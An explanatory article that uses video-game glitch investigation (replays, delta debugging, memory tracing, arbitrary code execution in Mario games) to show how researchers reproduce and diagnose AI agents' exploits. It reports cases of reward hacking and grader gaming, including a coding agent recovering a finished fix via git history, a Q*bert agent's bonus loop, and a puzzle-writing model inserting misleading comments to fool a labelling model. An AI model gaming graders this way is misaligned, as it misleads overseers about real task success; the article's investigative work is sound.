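A tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) plays back button inputs from a file, so investigators can reproduce a glitch without a player. They can do the same with an agent by sending its recorded actions to a fresh copy of the environment, without running the model. If a coding agent used `git show` to recover a finished fix, anyone who types the same command in the same repository should recover it too. Replaying the actions tests whether the environment has the fault, while running the model again tests how often the agent exploits it.

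Investigators can replay actions even when the model is no longer available. In one 2026 investigation, they could not query the main model.

To keep both options open, researchers need to save everything that could affect the run:

| What to save | Counterpart in a TAS | How researchers lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and the software that runs it | None, because the file replaces the player | The provider updates the model without changing its name |
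| Full prompt, including hidden instructions and descriptions of tools | None | The log keeps only the user's message |
| Environment version and a copy of its files and memory | The game version and a save state | An automatic update changes a library |
| Random seeds for the environment and the model | The random number generator's values in memory | The researchers set one seed and miss another |
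| Every action, with its timing | The buttons on each frame | The log summarises long commands |
| Every tool output | The console's responses, which the emulator recalculates | A web page changes or a server goes offline |

Some tool outputs, such as what a website returned last month, can't be recalculated the way an emulator recalculates everything a console did. An investigator can feed the saved outputs back to the model to see how it responds to them. Because this replay doesn't run the tools, it can't reveal a fault in them.

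For an agent, the equivalent of a save state is a copy of the environment from just before the exploit and all the text the model had read and written by then. For most language-model agents, that text is the model's whole memory of the task, because its weights don't change during a run. The copy is incomplete if the provider hides some of the model's reasoning or if the agent keeps notes somewhere else. Recording can also interfere with the run, as extra save states did in the emulator. For example, the agent could find and read a log file stored in its working folder.

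### Why an agent may not repeat itself

Even with everything in the table, a language model may act differently the second time. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software usually picks one at random using those probabilities. Researchers can remove this random choice by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token.

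The probabilities can still vary slightly, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can therefore change a sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A server that handles many users' requests together may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is. The difference rarely matters unless two tokens are almost tied, when it can change which one is more probable. The new token then becomes part of the model's input, so the rest of the run may change too. A fixed seed doesn't prevent this either, because it fixes the random draw but not the probabilities.

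Setting the temperature to zero also changes the behaviour under study. An exploit that appears in 2 percent of ordinary runs might never appear at zero, or it might appear every time. Neither result would measure how often it happens in normal use.

The environment also adds randomness. Two programs running side by side may finish in a different order from one run to the next, or a slow network may push a command past its time limit. Researchers can avoid most of these problems with small agents trained on old Atari games, because they can keep the whole neural network and the emulator on one machine. With language-model agents, they often have to settle for measuring how frequently the behaviour occurs.

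### How many runs are enough

Suppose an agent uses an exploit in a fraction *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of not seeing the exploit in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). If *p* is 2 percent, this minimum is 148.3, which rounds up to 149 runs.

The number of runs needed climbs quickly as the behaviour gets rarer. Five runs are enough for something that happens half the time, 29 for something that happens in one run out of ten, and 2,995 for something that happens in one out of a thousand. The agent that scored nearly a million points in *Q\*bert* was an easy case. Its network scored low in 22 of 30 evaluation runs, and if it used the trick in the other eight, ten runs would probably have been enough to see it again.

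The same formula also gives an upper limit on the rate when the exploit doesn't appear. If an investigator sees no occurrences in *n* runs, the rate is below about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. A hundred clean runs put it below about 3 percent, because a higher rate would produce a hundred clean runs less than one time in twenty. Ten clean runs rule out very little, since they are compatible with a rate of about one in four.

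Starting from just before the exploit can eliminate most of the runs needed to reproduce it. Suppose the agent reaches the vulnerable point in 10 percent of its runs and uses the exploit in 20 percent of those, for an overall rate of 2 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the exploit at least once, the investigator would need 149 runs from the beginning but only 14 from a copy of the environment saved at that point. The 20 percent applies only to runs that reach that point, so it would be wrong to report it as the overall rate.

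These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the rate stays the same. Ten runs on each of fifteen tasks are less informative than 150 independent tests if the exploit works on only one of the tasks. Repeating a run with the same seed on a deterministic system adds no information, because the result is always identical.

### When something happens only once

If the record is genuine, one occurrence proves that the behaviour is possible, but it gives little information about how often the behaviour happens. Seeing an exploit once in 149 runs is compatible with any rate from about 0.02 to 3.7 percent.

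People can also easily draw the wrong conclusion from how unlikely an event seems. One reader of Hackaday's article started from an IBM estimate of one cosmic-ray error a month for every 256 megabytes of memory. The Nintendo 64 has 4 megabytes, so at that rate a console would have an error about once every five years. pannenkoek2012 changed one specific bit out of the nearly 34 million in that memory.

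Odds of one in 34 million don't rule out the cosmic-ray theory, because they don't measure the chance that some player would record some interesting error. Many people play the game on camera, and viewers would have been just as interested if a different bit had flipped and sent Mario somewhere else. Most errors would do nothing visible or crash the game, and nobody would investigate them. There is still no direct evidence for the theory, and the same reasoning makes a rare electrical fault equally believable. Repetition would help to tell the two apart, because a faulty console may go wrong again, as dumpdome64's did, whereas a cosmic ray is no more likely to hit that console again than any other. If an agent's strange result recurs on only one server, that should raise the same suspicion about the hardware.

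Researchers who find an exploit during training face this selection problem on a larger scale. An agent may play a million games, and they may look only at the one with the highest score. If the exploit happens only once in a million games, 149 more games will almost certainly not show it. Training might later make the exploit common because it earned a high reward, so a newer version of the agent may also be worth testing. But if the researchers saved the starting state and the actions from that one game, they can replay it, which nobody could do for DOTA_Teabag.

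## Trace the behaviour to its cause

Once investigators can reproduce a behaviour, they can look for its cause. Glitch hunters watch the game's memory while the glitch happens, cut the inputs down to the few that matter, and change one condition at a time to see what stops the glitch. This usually leads them to the responsible code. They then use the code to predict an effect nobody has seen yet, and try to produce it.

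A small bug in a version of *Asteroids* for Atari's home computers shows most of this. If a player pauses the game, waits for "attract mode" (the display that runs when nobody is playing) and presses the space bar, the game resumes, but the player can't control anything and objects no longer collide. DanBoris (2020), posting on the AtariAge forums, reproduced the bug and then disassembled the game. The title page and the game share one main loop. The number at memory address $CC (hexadecimal) tracks the title page's changing colours, and the loop also uses it to determine which of the two is showing. Attract mode apparently leaves a nonzero number there, so the loop runs as if the title page were showing, without controls or collisions. If this is right, writing a zero to $CC should give the player control again without a restart.

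### Watching the memory

An emulator can display a game's whole memory, but the investigator has to work out what each number means. The usual method is elimination. To find where a game stores the number of lives, a player with three lives lists every address that contains a 3, loses a life, and keeps only the addresses that now contain a 2. The Nintendo Entertainment System has 2,048 bytes of working memory, so a few rounds usually leave one or two candidates. *Super Mario 64* has far more memory to search, and its players built a memory-watching program just for that game, which TASVideos lists as STROOP.

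The investigator can then have the emulator pause whenever an instruction writes to the chosen address, and read back from that instruction to find out why it ran.

The first number to watch in an agent is its reward. Many rewards are sums of several terms, and logging each term separately shows which one is growing. The investigator can then read the part of the transcript around the step where that term jumps. For a coding agent, it also helps to record which files the agent opened before it produced the answer.

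The cause may lie outside the game. TASVideos describes a glitch in an Atari 2600 game that depended on the player's ship getting a few pixels into an enemy submarine before dying. Years after the site published a run that used the glitch, Alyosha traced it to a fault in the emulator, which let the ship go further than a real console does. An agent exploit has more possible sources than a game glitch. The fault may be in the simulated world, in the software that connects the agent to it, or in the grader, and the score looks the same in each case.

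### Shortening the input automatically

A recorded run may contain thousands of inputs unrelated to the glitch. A program can remove them faster than an investigator can by hand. The standard method is delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt described in 2002. In their best-known example, a web browser crashed after 95 user actions, and the method cut these to 3.

Delta debugging tries to remove large pieces first and moves to smaller ones when that fails. Suppose a glitch follows eight button presses, but only presses 3 and 6 matter. The program first tries each half alone. Neither produces the glitch, because each contains only one of the two presses. The program then tries each quarter alone, then leaves out one quarter at a time. Whenever the glitch still occurs after a removal, the program continues with the shorter list.

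| Presses kept | Does the glitch happen? | What the program does next |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, then 5–8 | No, both times | Cuts the list into quarters |
| 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | No, all four times | Leaves out one quarter at a time |
| 3–8 | Yes | Drops 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4, 7, 8 | No | Puts 5 and 6 back |
| 3–6 | Yes | Drops 7 and 8 |
| 3, 4, 5 and 6, each alone | No, all four times | Leaves out one press at a time |
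| 4, 5, 6 | No | Puts 3 back |
| 3, 5, 6 | Yes | Drops 4 |
| 3, 6 | Yes | Drops 5 and stops |

This takes 16 tests if the program saves the result of each combination it tries. Eight presses have 255 possible combinations, and 95 actions have far too many to try.

When the program removes a press from a game's input, it should replace the press with a frame on which the player presses nothing. Deleting the frame would make everything afterwards happen a sixtieth of a second earlier, which might stop the glitch by itself.

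The remaining sequence of presses may still be longer than necessary, because the method guarantees only that removing any single press would stop the glitch from working. Suppose the player paused the game and later resumed it with the same button. If the program removes only the first press, the second one pauses the game, and if it removes only the second, the game stays paused. The program may therefore keep both presses, even though the glitch would still work without them.

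Each test on an agent can take many runs. If an exploit appears in 20 percent of runs, it takes 14 runs to establish each negative result with 95 percent confidence. Twelve of the 16 tests above were negative, so the whole reduction would take nearly 200 runs. If the exploit fails to appear by chance, the program keeps an action it could have dropped, but it never drops one that the exploit needs.

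The same method works on anything an investigator can divide into parts, including the files in an agent's working folder and the sentences in its prompt.

### The wall jump

The wall jump in *Super Mario Bros.* happens because the game tests for a floor under Mario before it has finished pushing him out of a wall. TASVideos lists three conditions for the trick, and this mechanism accounts for all of them.

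Mario must be moving towards the wall at more than one pixel per frame, which is a speed above 16 in the game's units of a sixteenth of a pixel per frame. His feet must meet the wall at a boundary between blocks, which comes every 16 pixels, because the game can treat only the top of a brick as a floor. He must also end up at least one pixel inside the wall, which TASVideos attributes to "some luck".

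A simplified example shows where the luck comes from. Suppose a wall begins at pixel 160 and Mario runs at it at 2.5 pixels a frame. If his leading edge is at 159.5 on one frame, it will be at 162 on the next, two pixels inside the wall, and he can jump. If it is at 158, it will reach only 160.5, and the game will push him out before he is deep enough. The screen shows only whole pixels, so a player can't always tell a position that works from one that doesn't. Someone making a tool-assisted speedrun can read the fraction from the game's memory and adjust it. For a related trick, TASVideos recommends pressing left for one frame during the run-up.

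The mechanism also implies that the wall's material shouldn't matter, and players can in fact jump off pipes as well as bricks. Mario can jump off the same wall a second time if he again has the right speed and height.

Forward and colleagues identified the same cause without inspecting the game's code or memory. They reproduced almost all the glitches in the three older Mario games, then used their knowledge of software to infer what had gone wrong. This method is much quicker than disassembly, but different faults can look identical on screen. They acknowledge that it misses details of how the programs work.

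Two other tricks in the game come from a single variable. It stores where the pipes and vines on the current screen lead, and the game updates it when the screen has scrolled far enough. If Mario gets unusually far to the right of the screen, he can enter a pipe while the variable still holds the previous destination. In level 4-2, this takes him to a room of shortcuts meant for players who find a hidden vine. If the screen gets ahead of Mario, he can turn back to an earlier pipe and use the next destination, which lets him skip part of level 8-4. Anyone who had traced one of these tricks to the variable could have predicted the other, even though the two look unrelated.

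### Parallel universes

*Super Mario 64* stores Mario's position in floating-point numbers. When the game looks for a floor beneath him, it converts his horizontal coordinates to 16-bit integers, which range from −32,768 to 32,767. The conversion drops the fraction and keeps the last 16 binary digits. For example, a coordinate of 65,636 is 1 0000 0000 0110 0100 in binary. The last 16 digits equal 100 in decimal, so the game looks for a floor at 100.

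In effect, the conversion adds or subtracts 65,536 until the number fits:

| Mario's actual position | Position the game tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | He stands on the floor there |
| 40,000 | −25,536 | There is no floor, because the level doesn't extend that far |
| 65,636.7 | 100 | He stands on the floor at 100 |
| 131,172 | 100 | He stands on the floor at 100 |

The level's floors therefore repeat every 65,536 units in each horizontal direction. Players call the repeats parallel universes. The game draws the level only once, so in a parallel universe Mario appears to stand on nothing.

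*Super Mario 64's invisible walls explained once and for all*, a forum discussion of a video by pannenkoek2012, notes that Mario has to move extremely fast to reach the next copy of a level. The copies are 65,536 units apart, but the largest levels are only 16,384 units across, and he can't cross the gap gradually because it has no floor. The game also checks for a floor at four points in each frame's movement, so on flat ground each quarter of the movement has to take him the full 65,536 units. This requires a speed of about 262,000 units a frame, when his normal running speed is about 32.

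Players can calculate which speeds will work before they try any. Finding one by trial and error would be very hard, because most enormous speeds would put Mario over empty space.

### Invisible walls

Pannenkoek2012's nearly four-hour video explains why Mario sometimes hits invisible obstacles in mid-air. Players had run into them since the game came out in 1996 and had come up with their own explanations.

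The game builds its levels from triangles and treats each one as a floor, a wall or a ceiling according to which way it faces. To stop Mario from getting inside solid objects, the game makes each ceiling block all the space above it up to the next floor. Most platforms have a ceiling on the underside and a floor on top, so nothing goes wrong. But the game rounds the coordinates of each triangle's corners to whole numbers, so some edges don't quite line up. A thin strip of ceiling may then have no floor above it, and it blocks Mario at every height above it. A wall above the ceiling doesn't end the blocked space, because only a floor does.

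Macil, one of the people in the discussion, estimates that each level has about half a dozen such places. Most of the strips are one unit wide, and Macil says Mario may hit one on only about one pass in eight. This figure follows from the game's four checks per frame. If Mario moves *v* units a frame, the checks are *v*/4 units apart, so the chance that one of them lands in a strip one unit wide is 4/*v*. That chance is one in eight at a running speed of 32 and one in two at a speed of 8. At 4 or below, he always hits the strip. The chances are lower where the strip has gaps.

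Macil also remembered some childhood theories about the game. After bouncing off the air above a giant mushroom, Macil wrongly decided that some mushrooms were off limits. When slow flips over an obstacle kept failing, Macil thought it might be better to jump straight at it with more speed and spend less time in the problem area. This seemed like superstition at the time, but the mechanism shows that it was correct.

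"Invisible wall" describes an effect with several causes. According to Ukikipedia's *Invisible wall*, the designers made some of them on purpose by leaving the texture off an ordinary wall, as in the hallway before the level Bowser in the Dark World. Speed is a simple way to tell the causes apart, since Mario should be able to get past a one-unit strip if he runs fast enough, but not past a deliberate wall.

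The explanation soon helped a player do something new. In the level Cool, Cool Mountain, Mario can leave a hut through its door but can't enter, because invisible collision around the hut keeps him from touching the door. Tom's Hardware's *28 years later, unopenable door in Super Mario 64's Cool, Cool Mountain* reports that the speedrunner Alexpalix, inspired by the video, found a way in. Alexpalix lured a large penguin to the door, got Mario stuck falling between two collision surfaces, and turned him into the doorway. This is better evidence for the explanation than old clips are, because pannenkoek2012 couldn't have fitted the explanation to a trick that nobody had done yet.

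### The Pokémon agent and the flowers

Agents' exploits in hand-written environments can be just as traceable as game glitches. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments, agents could "surf" on boxes because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground.

Peter Whidden trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red*, a long game in which useful rewards are far apart. To encourage exploration, Whidden rewarded the agent for seeing new screens. According to Whidden's account, published by Dharna and colleagues, the program compared each screen with a collection of shrunken screenshots. If none was similar enough, the agent earned a reward and the program added the screen to the collection.

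Rewarding the agent for new screens worked well at first, and the agent quickly left the room where the game begins. It then stayed in one part of the starting town. Whidden studied the spot and found animated water and flowers, and characters walking about. Together these kept producing screens that counted as new, so the agent could earn rewards more easily by staying there than by going to the next town.

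The combination of water, flowers and characters probably mattered. Suppose the water and the flowers have four animation frames each, and two characters can each stand in 20 places. The flowers alone would give only four different screens, while all four elements together would give 4 × 4 × 20 × 20, or 6,400 screens. Together they also change more of the picture at once, so a screen is more likely to differ enough from the saved ones to earn a reward.

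Whidden raised the amount by which a screen had to differ to earn a reward, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map, as the diagnosis predicted. This supports the diagnosis, but Whidden describes the change as a fix, and it is a fairly weak test. A higher threshold removes the reward for every small change on the screen, so it would also have worked if, say, text boxes had been the real attraction. Freezing the water, flowers and characters while leaving the threshold alone would have been a more specific test. An even easier check, because it needs no new training, would have been to go through a recording of the agent's screens and see what had changed in the ones that earned rewards.

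Dharna and colleagues say the behaviour required a reward for novelty, random animations, and an agent that saw raw pixels. Without any one of these, the agent would not have stayed to watch the flowers. Each fits the definition of a root cause, so it makes more sense to record all three than to argue about which was to blame. The researchers also warn that an agent that saw "flowers" instead of pixels might find some other endless source of novelty.

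### The Q\*bert glitch

The *Q\*bert* agent that scored nearly a million points is a harder case, because the people who trained it never found out why its trick worked. In this game, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour. The agent finished the first level and then jumped about seemingly at random, which kept the next level from starting.

The original experiment, in *Back to Basics*, suggests that the glitch depends on timing. Each run began with up to 30 steps in which the agent did nothing, and after that the network always chose the action it rated highest. The length of the wait was therefore probably the main difference between the eight runs that scored highly and the 22 that didn't. The researchers could have tried every possible wait and listed the ones that worked.

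In an AtariAge thread started by mckafka99 (2018), Atari players discussed what caused the glitch. One tried to move after completing the level but couldn't, and wondered whether the emulator was at fault. Others suspected that the agent was pressing opposite directions at once, or that it had to be on its last life. FujiSkunk had seen the glitch years before, though never consistently, and thought it came from moving the joystick during the end-of-level bonus. FujiSkunk was also fairly sure Coily had to be on the board.

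In April 2018 another player, gsampson35, reported triggering the glitch on a console, which ruled out the emulator as the cause. The player followed the agent's pattern, paused for a split second when the level ended, and then moved. The Atari Compendium, a reference site for Atari games, confirms that the pause is needed. If a player copies the agent's moves without it, a red Coily appears and the next round begins normally. The site also says a player can escape the glitch by jumping on the flying disc that remains at the lower left.

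People who had worked on the game could offer little help. Silicon UK's *‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q\*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive* reports that Warren Davis, one of the developers of the arcade version, said the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right". But he doubted that the arcade game, which is a different program from the Atari version, would do the same.

The best explanation so far came in July 2020, in another AtariAge thread (started by LS650, 2018), from a user called ChildOfCv who had studied how the game uses its memory. The game keeps a list of horizontal positions, one for each row of the pyramid where a falling object can appear. The address right after the list, $D0, holds the countdown for the end-of-level bonus, and the level ends when the countdown reaches zero.

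Coily normally moves one square at a time. He counts down through 14 animation states, picks his next square at state 7 and arrives there at state 0. But some events, including the end of a level, reset his state to a high number. If this happens after he has picked a square but before he arrives, he picks again and moves two squares. In the agent's pattern, the level ended with Q\*bert on the bottom row and Coily just above. ChildOfCv guesses that a double move took Coily past the bottom of the pyramid, into a nonexistent row 7. The game would then store his horizontal position one place beyond the end of the list, at $D0. Each time it did so, it would overwrite the countdown, which would never reach zero, and the bonus points would keep coming.

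This would explain why Coily has to be on the board, why he disappears from the screen but keeps making noises, and why the glitch is sensitive to timing. It also fits what FujiSkunk had remembered two years earlier. But ChildOfCv called it "just a theory" and had not yet looked at the memory during the glitch, and nobody reports doing so later in the thread.

The Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of memory, so anyone with a save state from the glitch should be able to run the test easily. If the theory is right, the number at $D0 should keep jumping back to Coily's horizontal position. A stronger test would start from an ordinary game and edit the memory at the end of a level to put Coily in row 7. If the glitch then happened without any of the agent's moves, that would strongly support the theory. The theory should also predict which of the 30 original runs would fail.

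### Evolved circuits

An investigator may have no program to disassemble. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using 100 cells and no clock. The circuit succeeded, but its wiring made little sense to an engineer.

Thompson found out which cells mattered by disabling them. A program picked a cell at random and held its output at a constant value. If the circuit still worked, the program left the cell disabled; otherwise, it restored the cell. It then picked another. This is a simple form of input reduction, with cells in place of button presses. Much of the circuit proved unnecessary. Some of the cells that mattered had no wired path to the output, so they must have affected it in some physical way that the circuit diagram doesn't show.

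Changing the conditions supported this. The circuit worked reliably only within the range of about ten degrees Celsius in which it had evolved, and it did worse when Thompson loaded the same design onto another part of the chip. A purely digital design shouldn't be so sensitive. These experiments showed which parts the circuit needed and when it would fail, but they didn't fully explain how it distinguished the tones.

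Bird and Layzell had more success in 2002 with a circuit meant to produce a steady 25-kilohertz signal. They had left out the capacitors that such a circuit normally uses to keep time. Dharna and colleagues recount that one circuit earned a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The grader had sampled the signal for only two thousandths of a second, which was too short to detect the fluctuation. Closer analysis showed that the circuit was a radio. Tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and the circuit amplified signals from nearby computers. If this explanation is right, the circuit should lose its signal when the computers are off, which anyone in the room could check.

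### What counts as an explanation

A good explanation predicts when the behaviour will fail. For the wall jump, it predicts failure if Mario moves too slowly or his feet meet the middle of a brick, and a player can check both in a minute. It is easy to stop too early, at a description like "the agent found a bug in the bonus" for the *Q\*bert* glitch, which doesn't predict when the glitch will happen.

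To test an explanation, investigators should also try to produce the behaviour without the supposed cause. Another *Super Mario Bros.* glitch can leave Mario small but able to throw fireballs. Players trigger it by touching the villain Bowser and the switch that ends the level on the same frame. TASVideos explains that the game keeps Mario's size and his power-up level in two separate variables, and that the double contact changes one without the other. Players can get similar results without going near Bowser by using a cheat device to interfere with these variables, which shows that the mismatch causes the glitch and that touching Bowser is just one way to create it.

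Removing a suspected cause to see whether the behaviour stops can mislead investigators if a second cause takes over. Suppose they think a coding agent got its answer by running `git show`, but it still gets full marks when they remove the project's history and run it again. They could still be right about the first run, because the agent may have used the history then and copied the answer from a build folder the second time. To check, they can replay the recorded actions from the original run without the history, since a replay can't switch to another method. If the replay fails, the original run needed the history.

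Investigators should also change only one thing at a time. If they delete the history, shorten the prompt and update a library together, and the exploit stops, they won't know which change stopped it.

### When there is no program to read

A fixed set of instructions determines everything that happens in *Super Mario 64*. Once players knew that the floor check keeps only 16 bits, they could predict what it would do at every position, including those nobody had visited. Some agents train in environments that have no fixed instructions from which to make such predictions.

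In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in *Doom* by having it practise in a learned simulator instead of the game itself. The simulator consisted of two neural networks trained on recordings of the game. One compressed each picture into a short list of numbers, and the other predicted the next list from the current one and the agent's action.

Dharna and colleagues recount that in some runs the agent moved in a way that kept the simulator's monsters from ever shooting fireballs. It could also move so as to "extinguish" a fireball that had begun to form, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber reported that, with the simulator at its most predictable, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 time steps there but only 193 in *Doom* itself, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random.

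A fireball that fades in mid-air is enough to prove that something is wrong, but finding the cause is much harder. *Doom* has instructions that create, move and remove fireballs, and someone could read them, whereas the simulator has only a large set of numerical weights, all of which may contribute to every prediction. An investigator therefore has no single faulty line to find, even with tools that read a model's internal activity.

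Experiments can still test a suspected cause. Ha and Schmidhuber suspected that the agent was steering the simulator into situations unlike its training data, where its predictions were wrong. They made the predictions more random, which should make this harder. At the best setting, the agent's average fell to 918 steps in the simulator but rose to 1,092 in the real game, which is good evidence for the general diagnosis. They also noted that the agent could see the simulator's internal state, which no player of *Doom* can. Training another agent without that access would show how much the access contributed.

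These experiments can't cover the cases nobody tries. If the agent's movements put out fireballs in a thousand tests, the investigator has learned about those thousand situations and can make a reasonable guess about similar ones. A different sequence of movements might have the same effect for unrelated reasons.

A language model that acts as a grader raises the same difficulty. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, which uses one model to write programming puzzles and another to label the skills each puzzle requires, with the aim of collecting puzzles for every combination of skills. In one experiment, the first model began to put comments at the top of simple code, claiming that the puzzle needed advanced skills. The second model copied these claims into its labels, so the collection looked far more varied than it was.

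The researchers stopped this by showing the second model only the code. As with the *Pokémon* agent, the repair also served as a test. This test was specific because it removed the comments and left the puzzles unchanged. Delta debugging could narrow the cause further by deleting one phrase at a time until the label changed. This would identify the words that misled the grader in that puzzle, but not other words that might do the same.

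## Judge how far the exploit could go

Once investigators know what causes an exploit, they still have to work out what else the same fault could do, because they may have seen only its mildest effect. *The Lost Levels*, the Japanese sequel to *Super Mario Bros.*, has an error that can write a number into a byte the game never uses, with no visible effect. If the error occurs a second time, the game usually crashes, but if the player has put certain enemies and fireballs in the right places beforehand, it jumps to the ending.

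The jump to the ending is a case of arbitrary code execution (ACE), in which the game runs instructions the player chose. In the best-understood cases, ACE happens when several small faults combine, most of which would be harmless alone.

### How data becomes instructions

A console's memory is a row of numbered places, called addresses, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Some of these numbers are data, such as Mario's height or his coin count, and others are instructions. The processor keeps track of the address of its next instruction, reads the number stored there, carries out the operation it stands for, and moves on. On these old consoles, nothing marks a number as data or as an instruction, so if a fault sends the processor to an address that holds data, it runs the data as instructions.

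IgorOliveira66X (2026), in *Submission #10588*, gives a small example from *Super Mario World*. Suppose six addresses in a row hold the numbers 169, 24, 141, 25, 0 and 107. They could be the positions of six objects on the screen. If the processor arrives at the first of them, it does this:

| Numbers | What the processor does |
|---|---|
| 169, 24 | Picks up the number 24 |
| 141, 25, 0 | Stores it at address 25 |
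| 107 | Goes back to what it was doing before |

Address 25 is where the game keeps Mario's power-up status, so these six positions would change his power-up.

Players have written whole programs this way. In *Pokémon Red*, each kind of item has a number that the processor can also read as an instruction. Cecil and colleagues swapped and threw away items until the numbers in memory formed a short program that read the controller. Part of the player's starting money was stored directly before the program, so the processor would run those digits too. By luck, they form an instruction to skip ahead zero places, which does nothing, and the team left them there.

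The player also needs a way to send the processor to the wrong place. Games often provide one because they keep lists of addresses. For example, a game uses an enemy's number to look up the address of the routine that controls its behavior, then jumps to that address. If a fault produces a number with no entry, the game reads whatever lies past the end of the list, treats it as an address, and jumps to it.

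### The Super Mario World credits warp

The credits warp takes a player from an early level of *Super Mario World* straight to the credits. *Submission #4315* (Masterjun, 2014) explains how it begins. Mario can ride Yoshi, a dinosaur that eats things with its tongue. The game keeps each moving object in a numbered slot and records which slot is on Yoshi's tongue. If the tongue catches a coin at the same moment that Mario touches it, the coin disappears but the record stays, so Yoshi is left holding an empty slot.

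The game then loads an enemy called a Charging Chuck into that slot, which places it on Yoshi's tongue. Chucks have a setting that gives Mario a power-up when Yoshi eats one. The developers seem to have left it on by accident, and it normally has no effect because another setting lets the tongue pass through a Chuck. The empty slot gets around this protection because the tongue never has to catch the Chuck.

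When Yoshi swallows the Chuck, the game looks up the routine that applies the Chuck's power-up. The Chuck has no such routine, so the game gets a wrong address and the processor jumps to a place where the console has no memory. Because no chip there supplies an instruction, the processor reads whatever number was last on the wires, which at first is a 1 left over from the address. Runners call this "open bus".

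*Submission #6432* (Doomsday31415, BrunoVisnadi and Masterjun, 2019) traces what happens next, one instruction at a time. The number 1 is a valid instruction that makes the processor fetch another number. It fetches a 23 from the level's scenery data because of where Yoshi is standing. The instruction 23 makes it fetch a number from an address that depends on the controller. With the right buttons pressed, that number is 6. The processor then runs a long series of accidental instructions as it moves towards the addresses where the players' current button presses can be read.

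Before the processor gets there, it has to cross some addresses that belong to other hardware, where many of the numbers it could read would send it back. It is repeating the instruction 248 when it reaches them, but at one address it reads 251 instead. This puts it into a mode in which it imitates an older chip, and in that mode it can get the rest of the way. Doomsday31415 and colleagues call this a miracle. In February 2026 a user called oddboo explained on TASVideos' *User Files for Super Mario World* why the processor reads 251. In binary, 248 is 11111000. The hardware at that address supplies only the last two digits, both 1, and open bus supplies the rest, which makes 11111011, or 251.

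The processor then reaches the eight controller addresses, which cover four controllers, so the buttons held on each frame become eight numbers that it runs as instructions. On the first frame, the buttons return the processor to its normal mode and make it wait for the next frame. On the second, they repair other settings that the accident disturbed. On the third, they call a part of the game that normally helps start the credits, then restart the main loop, and the screen fades and the credits play.

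The whole run takes 2,505 frames, or 41.68 seconds. Masterjun's 2014 version took 18 frames longer, partly because it used five frames of instructions instead of three. Doomsday31415 and colleagues also found ways to use only two frames of instructions, but these worked only in an emulator. TASVideos' *Publication History of Super Mario World* dates the 41.68-second run to 4 July 2019 and lists it as console-verified.

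### From an emulator to a person with a controller

Masterjun had already used arbitrary code execution to reach the credits of *Super Mario World* in 2012. In January 2014, at the charity event Awesome Games Done Quick, a replay device played a different run on a real console, and that run programmed Snake and Pong into the game. *Submission #4156* (Masterjun, 2014) explains that the run put a flying block in Yoshi's mouth instead of a Chuck, and used object positions to direct the processor towards the controllers.

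A year later, the speedrunner SethBling did a credits warp by hand on an unmodified console, finishing in 5 minutes 59.6 seconds. According to Hackaday, this method also had Yoshi eat a Chuck, but the instructions came from the positions of objects. The game stores each object's horizontal position in a table, and SethBling spent most of the run carrying objects to exact places so that the table held the right numbers. After Yoshi swallowed the Chuck, the processor ran those numbers as instructions. According to freek.dev's *Reprogramming Super Mario World* (2015), they changed the game's mode from 20 (playing a level) to 28 (partway through the credits).

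A Hackaday reader said SethBling had practised with an emulator script that showed where to put each object, then memorised the positions. Hackaday credits the discovery to the player Jeffw356, who had performed the warp on an emulator. Doomsday31415 and colleagues credit Masterjun with finding that Yoshi could eat the Chuck. The two credits may refer to different parts of the trick.

People then got much faster. *Speedrunner 'Beats' Super Mario World Within A Minute* (Key, 2018) reports that by early 2018 SethBling had reached the credits in under 55 seconds by holding down buttons on four controllers. Guinness World Records' *Fastest completion of Super Mario World (0 Exit)* lists a run of 41.022 seconds by FURiOUS in June 2020. Guinness may not start its clock where TASVideos does, so this doesn't mean a person beat the tool-assisted run.

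The fault can be used for more than reaching the credits. In 2016 SethBling used *Super Mario World* glitches to enter 331 bytes of instructions by hand. Fortune (2016) reports that these were the code for Flappy Bird. In July 2026 IgorOliveira66X submitted a run of 2 hours 42 minutes that rewrites the game's music, graphics and text during play.

Much of that run relies on one small change. On every frame, *Super Mario World* runs a routine that ends with a return instruction, and more than 500 unused bytes follow it. IgorOliveira66X removed the return and wrote new code in the unused space, so the processor continued into that code sixty times a second. The player then no longer needed to repeat the original glitch. IgorOliveira66X learned some basic ideas about ACE only during the project, with help from ChatGPT.

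### A crash in The Lost Levels

On 13 March 2025, a casual player called Luigi's Sidekick posted a clip of *The Lost Levels* crashing in its final level, 8-4. The Nintendo Switch's library of old games, which the player was using, displayed an error message and returned to the menu. Nothing more happened until speedrunners noticed the clip, according to GamesRadar's *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game, casually posts the clip*.

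That was on 28 March. The speedrunner Simplistic6502 was the first to reproduce the crash in an emulator and research its cause, according to *Mario's Next ACE*. Four days later, the runners submitted a tool-assisted run that used the crash to reach the game's ending.

alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues (2025), in *Submission #9613*, trace the crash to the way the game makes room for large enemies. It has a few slots for enemies, and a long firebar (a rotating chain of fire) needs two of them, as does Bowser. If no second slot is free, the search for one runs past the end of the slots until it finds a zero, and the game writes a number there.

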